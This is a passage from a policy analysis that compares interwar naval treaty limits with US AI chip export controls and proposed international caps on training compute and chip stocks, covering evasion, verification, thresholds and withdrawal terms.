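The 2022 and 2023 rules did not limit how many conforming chips China could buy. A January 2025 rule would have set quotas for many other countries, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

Demand for weaker chips depended on whether buyers expected to get better ones. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, another card that Nvidia had cut down to meet the rules, in 2025 because they hoped Washington would allow something better. By October 2026 they had largely lost that hope and were short of computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a similar card, the RTX PRO 5500, mainly for inference.

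Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts total orders from China above 6 million cards, while one of its sources expected Nvidia to make no more than 3 million worldwide in 2027. Another said Nvidia had warned its partners that they might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they ordered, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards. The orders probably overstate real demand, since buyers who expect only a fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need. But they suggest that buyers who cannot get powerful chips will try to compensate with large numbers of weaker ones.

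### The rule of January 2026

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a limit on quantity and provided for case-by-case review of licences for chips with a performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is within 1 per cent of the performance threshold, so the bureau probably chose the figure to fit a chip already on sale, much as the 10,000-ton limit suited Britain's existing Hawkins class.

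The limit on quantity compares sales of the same product in the two countries:

performance shipped to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × performance shipped to US customers

Both sides of the formula cover everything shipped from the product's US commercial launch to the date of the licence application. Every H200 has the same performance, so Nvidia could sell China one for every two it had sold to US customers. The bureau wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

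This combines a unit limit with a quantity limit. The quantity limit applies only to what China buys, so it doesn't cap China's total stock, which includes chips that China makes or already has. Each product has its own allowance, so approving another product raises the total China can buy. Each allowance also grows with American purchases of that product, and would stop growing once American customers moved on to newer chips.

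The exporter also has to show that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The naval treaties had no independent check on declared tonnage. The testing must be done in the United States, although the H200 is made in Taiwan. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a 25 per cent import duty that President Trump imposed on such chips at the same time, so the government would earn money from the trade.

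The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, but in July an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

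The main obstacle by then was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would have added more than half to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China.

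On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Even at $20,000 a chip, those sales would cover only 120,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold or the reported size of that stock is too high.

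The 50 per cent ceiling had little chance to restrain anyone. Chinese companies wanted more chips than they received, but their own government stopped their purchases before they reached the American limit.

Chinese companies could also rent powerful chips in other countries. On 16 November the United States issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule also added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

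### Comparison with treaty cruisers

Nvidia designed chips close to the US thresholds, much as naval designers planned cruisers close to the limit of 10,000 tons. The H20 came within 1.4 per cent of the performance threshold, and Nvidia improved features that the rule did not measure. Nvidia also responded faster than the navies, which took two and a half years to lay down their first 10,000-ton treaty cruisers. It had the A800 ready almost at once, because slowing the connections of an existing chip is much easier than designing a cruiser.

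Jellicoe complained that the limit on cruisers pulled designs upwards. The US export rules are not evidence that a limit can do this, because the A800, H800, H20 and RTX 4090 D were all weaker versions of designs that Nvidia already had, and American customers kept buying the full versions. Navies built to the maximum because they feared meeting a rival's larger cruiser, while Nvidia did so because a better permitted chip was easier to sell, and it would have had the same motive if China had had no rival.

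The Treaty of Versailles is a closer match in one respect, since the victors imposed its limits on Germany, which then designed *Deutschland* to fit them. But the chips' designer was an American company, and its own government could change the rule without anyone else's consent. The bureau took a year to close the gap that had allowed the A800 and H800, while the naval powers took eight years to close the one that Japan used for *Ryujo*, because they had to agree on a new treaty.

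The comparison is weakest for training runs, because a developer can combine chips that each meet the export limits, while two 10,000-ton cruisers could not be combined into a 20,000-ton ship. By performance alone, about 13,700 H20s would equal DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, and DeepSeek could have used them all for one run. A cap on each training run would count the FLOP from every chip in it, so a developer could not get around it by using more, weaker chips.

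### Training runs near legal thresholds

The European and Californian laws, which set thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, would give better evidence about a cap on training runs. If developers behaved like cruiser designers, many runs would stop just below these thresholds.

Leading developers have gone well past the thresholds for training compute. Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, and its estimate for Grok 4 is five times the Californian threshold. But most of these developers had little reason to stay below the thresholds. The European duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and the Californian law in January 2026, while Grok 4 came out in July 2025. An American executive order of 2023 had required developers to report runs above 10^26, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

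Even now, the incentive to stay below the thresholds is weaker than it was for cruisers, because a developer may exceed them if it accepts extra duties. For a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, those duties may be a smaller burden than the capability the model would lose if training stopped early. A smaller developer whose run would barely cross a threshold has more reason to stay below it.

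Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether training runs were clustered below a threshold, because many developers do not publish their training FLOP and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the estimate for a model is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be 4 × 10^24, far below the European threshold, or 1.6 × 10^25, well above it.

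## Whether the naval record supports pairing the two AI limits

The naval treaties suggest an argument for limiting both a country's stock of AI chips and the size of each training run. It has four premises:

1. When a treaty limits only the size of each unit, builders adopt the limit as their standard size and can build as many units as they like.
2. When a treaty limits only the total, builders put it into a few very large units.
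3. The two limits together held back the building of battleships.
4. Chips are related to training runs as a navy's tonnage was to its ships.

The conclusion is that an AI agreement should limit both chips and training runs. The premises about size limits and battleships are based on what navies built between the wars. The premise about using a total limit alone is based mostly on reasoning, because hardly anyone tried it. Whether the analogy between chips and tonnage holds depends on how AI training works.

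### A limit on size alone

Cruisers are the best evidence for the first premise. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes a competition in ships of the maximum 10,000 tons. Destroyers stayed far below the same limit, which shows that builders compete at the maximum size only when they want units about that big or bigger.

A cap on training runs would probably meet this condition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that these proposals commonly set a training-compute threshold and regulate any AI above it. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP. This is so far below the largest runs that companies now training advanced models would have every reason to train right up to it, though a company making a small model for one narrow task would not.

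The point about numbers is weaker for AI. Going from ten cruisers to 20 roughly doubled a navy's strength, but training 20 models at the limit instead of ten does not double a country's power, because it could already copy its best model for almost nothing. Extra runs are useful mainly as experiments, since a developer that can try more versions finds out sooner which methods work. Otherwise, a country multiplies its AI power by adding chips to run more copies. The main weakness of the cruiser rules was that they left the number of ships unlimited, but for an AI agreement the number of chips is a bigger concern than the number of runs.

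### A limit on the total alone

In two naval cases, the limit on total tonnage was almost the only constraint, and the two point in different directions. The four carriers that the United States built from scratch were all well below the limit on each ship, so in practice only the total constrained them. The navy still did not put all its carrier tonnage into one or two very large ships.

Germany came closer to what the premise predicts. It stayed within its total tonnage limit but secretly exceeded the size limit on each battleship. Admiral Raeder explained that a navy with only a few battleships wants each to be as strong as possible, which makes sense.

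The premise is more plausible for AI than it was for navies. A navy that put its tonnage into a few huge ships had only those ships for 20 years. But a developer that puts all its chips into one huge training run can use them afterwards to run as many copies of the model as they will support.

The strongest part of the case for having both limits is arithmetic, and it depends on almost nothing in naval history. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A treaty that limited only chips would have to leave a country fewer than 80 H100s to stop it from reaching 10^24 FLOP within a year. Even to stop a run the size of Grok 4's, the treaty could allow only about 40,000, when China alone has an estimated 1.12 million. A cap on chips can therefore prevent large runs only if it also prevents most ordinary use of AI.

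### Both limits on battleships

According to figures in Arms Control Wonk, the United States, Britain and Japan gave up almost 1.8 million tons of capital ships in the Washington settlement, then began only two new capital ships before the end of 1936. But construction stopped mainly because of the building holiday. Navies kept building aircraft carriers, which were subject to limits on both ship size and total tonnage but not to the holiday.

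So the premise overstates what the two limits achieved, although they probably made the building holiday easier to accept, because each government knew what it would be allowed to build when the holiday ended.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is more like the treaty's holiday on battleship building than its limits on ship size and total tonnage. It would ban training runs larger than a cap set below what developers have already done, with no fixed end. The battleships are a reasonable precedent for such a halt, but the carriers are a better one for an agreement that lets countries keep building up to two caps.

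### Chips and tonnage

The fourth premise is false if taken literally, because a training run uses chips only until it ends, while a battleship counted toward a navy's total tonnage for as long as the navy kept it.

The two AI limits would still have different effects. The cap on training runs limits how capable any one model can become, while the cap on chips limits how many copies can work at once and how quickly a country could train a banned model if it cheated or left the agreement. With 1 million chips, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about two weeks.

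Whether an agreement needs both limits therefore depends on its purpose. If governments want only to prevent the most capable models, a limit on runs might be enough while everyone obeys it. Scher and colleagues cite a nuclear treaty of this kind, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each American or Soviet underground test to 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests. If governments also want to restrict how much AI each country can use, or to have time to react to a breach, they need some limit on chips as well.

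### Adding up permitted runs

A developer barred from a single training run of 10^25 FLOP could still do ten runs of 10^24. Ten separate models would not automatically equal one larger model, just as two treaty cruisers did not equal a battleship. The problem is that runs can build on each other, because a developer can save a model's parameters at the end of one run and start the next run from them.

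The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits each training run but has no rule for adding successive runs together. It defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, and it limits each round of further training to 10^23 FLOP. Forty such rounds would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as DeepSeek-R1 used in all its training.

The draft's inspectors could stop this, because they would see the code and the data before approving a run of this size and could refuse the second round or the fortieth. This would probably work at a single site. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) raises the harder case of a developer that spreads a run across several companies or countries, so that nobody at any one site sees more than a permitted amount. It treats this as an accounting problem, separate from finding hidden chips.

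A better rule would count FLOP by model instead of by run, including the training of any earlier model the developer started from. Inspectors would then need a reliable history of each model, which is harder to establish than the size of a single run. But a developer who exceeded the limit through a long chain of small runs would clearly be in breach.

### Better training methods

A cap in FLOP does not limit what a developer can achieve with each FLOP. If methods become three times as efficient each year, in less than six years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match what took 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite an older estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, or about a 2.5-fold improvement a year.

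Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that limiting training compute would not pause AI development, even if the limit were lower than what developers commonly use. Progress would continue through better data and methods. Navies also kept improving their ships under the treaty's limits, as when *Nelson*'s designers saved weight and the Americans increased the elevation of their guns.

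One answer is to lower the cap each year to match. After four years of threefold cuts, it would be about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in roughly three weeks. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think this would be undesirable even if it were possible.

They would instead ban research into better methods and restrict larger permitted runs to an approved list of techniques. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version of the plan, explained that limiting only compute or only research would let progress continue through the other. He also called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. The naval treaties are no guide here, because they never restricted research into ship design.

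A cap on chips would slow this research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. That is another reason to combine the limits, though the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

### Using finished models

Daley points out that some models gain new abilities when they do more computation while answering, with no further training. A cap on training runs does not limit that computation. The cap on ships also limited how much a navy could use them, because each ship could be in only one place at a time, whereas a cap on training does not limit how much a model is used once it is trained.

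Lamberth and Scharre regard training as the most effective stage for controlling access through chips. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so chips become a much weaker point of control once a model has spread. That holds for one person running one copy, but a government or company that wants to run millions of copies at once would still need many chips. The objection therefore counts heavily against capping training runs alone and gives some support to capping both runs and chips.

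### Civilian chips and the charge of a category error

Some critics reject the whole comparison with arms control. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that they see nuclear analogies as a distraction from what is new about AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They regard it as a general-purpose capability that depends on a country's industry. (According to a note at the end of their article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this argument.)

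One of their reasons is that the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. This is a good argument against limiting particular uses of AI, but a weaker one against limiting chips and training runs, because those limits apply regardless of use.

Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that inspections or ceilings could work on computing time, trained models or talent. Yet they want strict US export controls on chips, including chips already in use abroad, and officials could not enforce these controls without tracking the chips. They admit that present enforcement is poor. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips.

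Their argument about trust is more serious. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty on American companies while the Chinese government ignores it, and they compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. Governments also cheated on the naval treaties, which they had negotiated freely, but the limits on battleships survived the cheating. Cheating might do more harm under an AI agreement if a single hidden run could produce a dangerous model.

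The civilian value of chips is the best objection to capping them. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They note that the arms treaties of 1868 to 1936 restricted submarines, aircraft and poison gas without restricting the underlying science or engines. A cap on training runs would fit that pattern, but a cap on AI chips would be more like a cap on engines.

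The Washington treaty dealt with a similar problem in merchant ships, which navies could arm and use as cruisers. Article XIV, as printed in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, prohibited any peacetime preparation for arming them, except strengthening the decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. The treaty did not limit the number or size of merchant ships. Britain, which had far more suitable ships than anyone else, would hardly have accepted such a limit.

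A cap on training runs resembles Article XIV, because both let owners keep their civilian equipment but forbid them to prepare it for one dangerous purpose. A cap on all AI chips would restrict civilian goods more than the naval powers ever did. It would also cost much more than most arms agreements. Scher compares Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025 with the market of about $10 billion for the ozone-depleting chemicals that countries agreed to ban. That exaggerates the gap, because it compares a company's value with the size of a market. Even so, Scher's own rough estimate is that the AI industry is about 30 times larger.

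### Counting chips and weighing runs

An article in 19FortyFive attributes the Washington treaty's success partly to battleships being "easy to define and hard to hide". Chips are small and easy to move, but they are fairly easy to count when they are new. Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. Buildings that house large numbers of chips are also conspicuous. One H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 uses as much as a town.

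The size of a training run is more like a ship's weight. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a site has and how fast they are, but they cannot see what the chips are doing. In 90 days, 100,000 chips could do about 310 permitted runs of 10^24 FLOP each, one banned run about 310 times the limit, or no training at all. Naval attachés who misjudged a battleship's weight were usually wrong by about a fifth, but an analyst who sees only the outside of a data centre could misjudge a run's size by a factor of hundreds.

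Counting chips is therefore easier than measuring training runs, just as counting ships was easier than weighing them, and the difference is larger in AI. A low cap on training runs widens it further, since 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. MIRI concedes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would be much easier to notice, but it gave this little weight because it wanted a cautious limit.

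The naval treaties depended on each government's word, whereas the draft agreement would put inspectors at the declared sites. They could repeat part of a declared computation to check the result. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips, which hampers training much more than it hampers running finished models. In his 2025 talk, Scher said research on such methods was at an early stage.

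Inspecting a training run can expose sensitive information in a way that counting ships did not. Daley explains that to work out a run's size, a monitor may need to know how a site connects its chips, how heavily it uses them, what traffic passes between them and what the training consists of. The monitor could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory works. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and gives its rival grounds to demand more access. Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a party is complying, but he says it is conjecture whether they could work against a hostile state.

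AI is easier to check in one respect. False ship sizes also made a navy's total tonnage false, but a count of chips does not depend on what anyone declares about training runs. Inspectors could compare the total work declared at a site with what its chips could have done, and a large gap might mean a hidden run. This check requires a complete register of chips and records of their use, but not a cap on the number of chips.

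### What counts as one run, and the floor below it

The dispute over the water in *Nelson*'s hull arose because the definition of tonnage did not clearly cover it. The draft definition of a training run has one good safeguard against this sort of dispute. It counts operations in the 16-bit format or the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher figure, so a developer cannot lower the count by changing the format. But it leaves open whether to count the computation one model uses to generate training examples for another. The text of a paired limit should specify this and how to add up successive runs.

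Every limit also needs a floor, a size below which it doesn't apply, because nobody can inspect every computer. Japan designed *Ryujo* to stay under the 10,000-ton floor for carriers, and later designed torpedo boats to stay under the 600-ton floor for surface warships. Owners of AI chips are likely to use the floors in an AI agreement the same way. With the 16 H100s that the draft lets an owner keep outside the declared sites, the owner could do about 20 training runs a year, each just below the size that must be reported.

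The draft includes some safeguards against evasion. It prohibits owners from linking small groups of chips into a larger cluster or rotating them among sites to avoid monitoring, and it limits both the memory and the speed of an unmonitored cluster. The 1930 treaty similarly attached conditions to its exemption for ships of 600 to 2,000 tons, but it attached none to the exemption Japan used, which covered smaller ships. A floor is therefore safer if the units below it also have to meet conditions. The floor should also be easy to lower. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might have to fall to eight H100s, the figure Scher had used in his talk.

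### Existing models and further training

Scher and colleagues would treat existing AI models much as the Washington treaty treated *Hood*, which Britain kept although it exceeded the size limit. Models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would remain in use, but nobody could train a new one above that limit. Countries without such models would have some reason to complain that the cap protected the leaders.

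The treaty set a year for scrapping *Hood*, and an AI agreement could likewise list models by name, with a retirement date for those that companies have kept private. It could not retire models whose parameters anyone can download. The quarrel over *Mutsu*, which Japan had commissioned just before it argued for keeping her, suggests that the parties could also choose a cut-off date that had already passed and treat any model completed later as new. If the agreement instead exempted every model finished before it took effect, developers would rush to finish larger ones.

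Retained models need a limit on improvements as well. The Washington treaty allowed up to 3,000 tons of extra protection on a retained ship, and the draft agreement allows further training of up to 10^23 FLOP on an existing model. This would be about 2.5 per cent of the original training compute for DeepSeek-R1 and about 0.02 per cent for Grok 4. These small shares may be misleading, because a short period of further training can change a model's abilities considerably.

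The naval allowance applied to each ship, however many times its owner rebuilt it. The draft's allowance applies to each training run, so a paired limit should replace it with a lifetime allowance for each model. The new allowance should probably also not depend on the purpose of the training. A simple number would be easier to apply than the naval rule, which depended on the purpose of the work and which governments argued over for years.

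Limits on training would not cover improvements that leave a model's parameters unchanged. Scher and colleagues mention that a new way of instructing an old model could make it perform much better. Their agreement would let its technical staff test models for such gains and then propose lower thresholds.

### Changing the limits

The Washington treaty required a conference after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would be more than 6,000 times as efficient after eight years.

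Scher and colleagues would hold a review every three years, and the same rate would give a 27-fold improvement between reviews. They would also let the head of the agreement's technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto approval. This allows a quick temporary reduction, but either country could easily stop it from becoming permanent. It might be better to keep an emergency reduction in force until both countries agreed to end it, though governments would be less willing to accept such a rule.

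Raising a limit needs different safeguards. The governments that raised the battleship limit in 1938 relied on rumours that Japan refused to deny. An AI agreement should specify what evidence about a country outside it would justify a higher limit, and who would judge it. It should also state how far the limit could rise, so that the parties don't have to negotiate a new figure during a crisis.

### Ending the agreement

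Finke examines how an agreement that caps training compute might loosen or end. He looks at the Washington treaty and at later agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None of them set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly covered a country that wanted to leave before then.

He grades seven possible conditions for relaxing a cap by their accuracy (how well they track whether AI has become safe to develop) and sovereignty (how much freedom they leave each country).

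| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None specified | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
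| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties agree later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, but the only condition that scores high on it is progress in safety and preparedness, which nobody yet knows how to define. He therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

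Naval history supports one of his worries about fixed dates. He expects developers to prepare for a cap to expire, and Japan timed many of its ships to be finished in 1937, just after the treaties lapsed. His plan keeps this weakness, because any party that preferred to race could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the cap to expire. A safer default would keep the cap in force until the parties agreed to replace it, but that would deter governments that wanted a definite way out.

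Finke bases the four months on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. He wants members to have time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to catch up. But a member that leaves may already have the chips. With 1 million of them, it could finish repeating Grok 4's training about two weeks after its notice ran out. Even with 100,000, it would need less than five months.

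Other countries had more time with battleships. Almost three years passed between Japan's notice and the laying of *Yamato*'s keel. Finke puts Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period, but it came less than 13 years after the signing. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the Washington treaty's relative success. That treaty bound all its members until the end of 1936, but Japan left at the first opportunity.

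Scher and colleagues want an agreement of unlimited duration, with 12 months' notice of withdrawal. A departing country would have to hand over its larger clusters and its chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and other countries could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence. They found no clear precedent for such terms. The naval treaties didn't include them, and Japan kept its whole fleet when it left. Because a country that had decided to leave might well refuse to give up its chips, Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

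A paired agreement should also survive one member's departure. Under the Washington treaty, one country's notice ended the limits for all five, so Japan's decision also released Britain and the United States from their total tonnage limits. An AI agreement could instead keep the remaining members bound, but let them raise their limits by a stated amount if the country that left exceeded its old limits.
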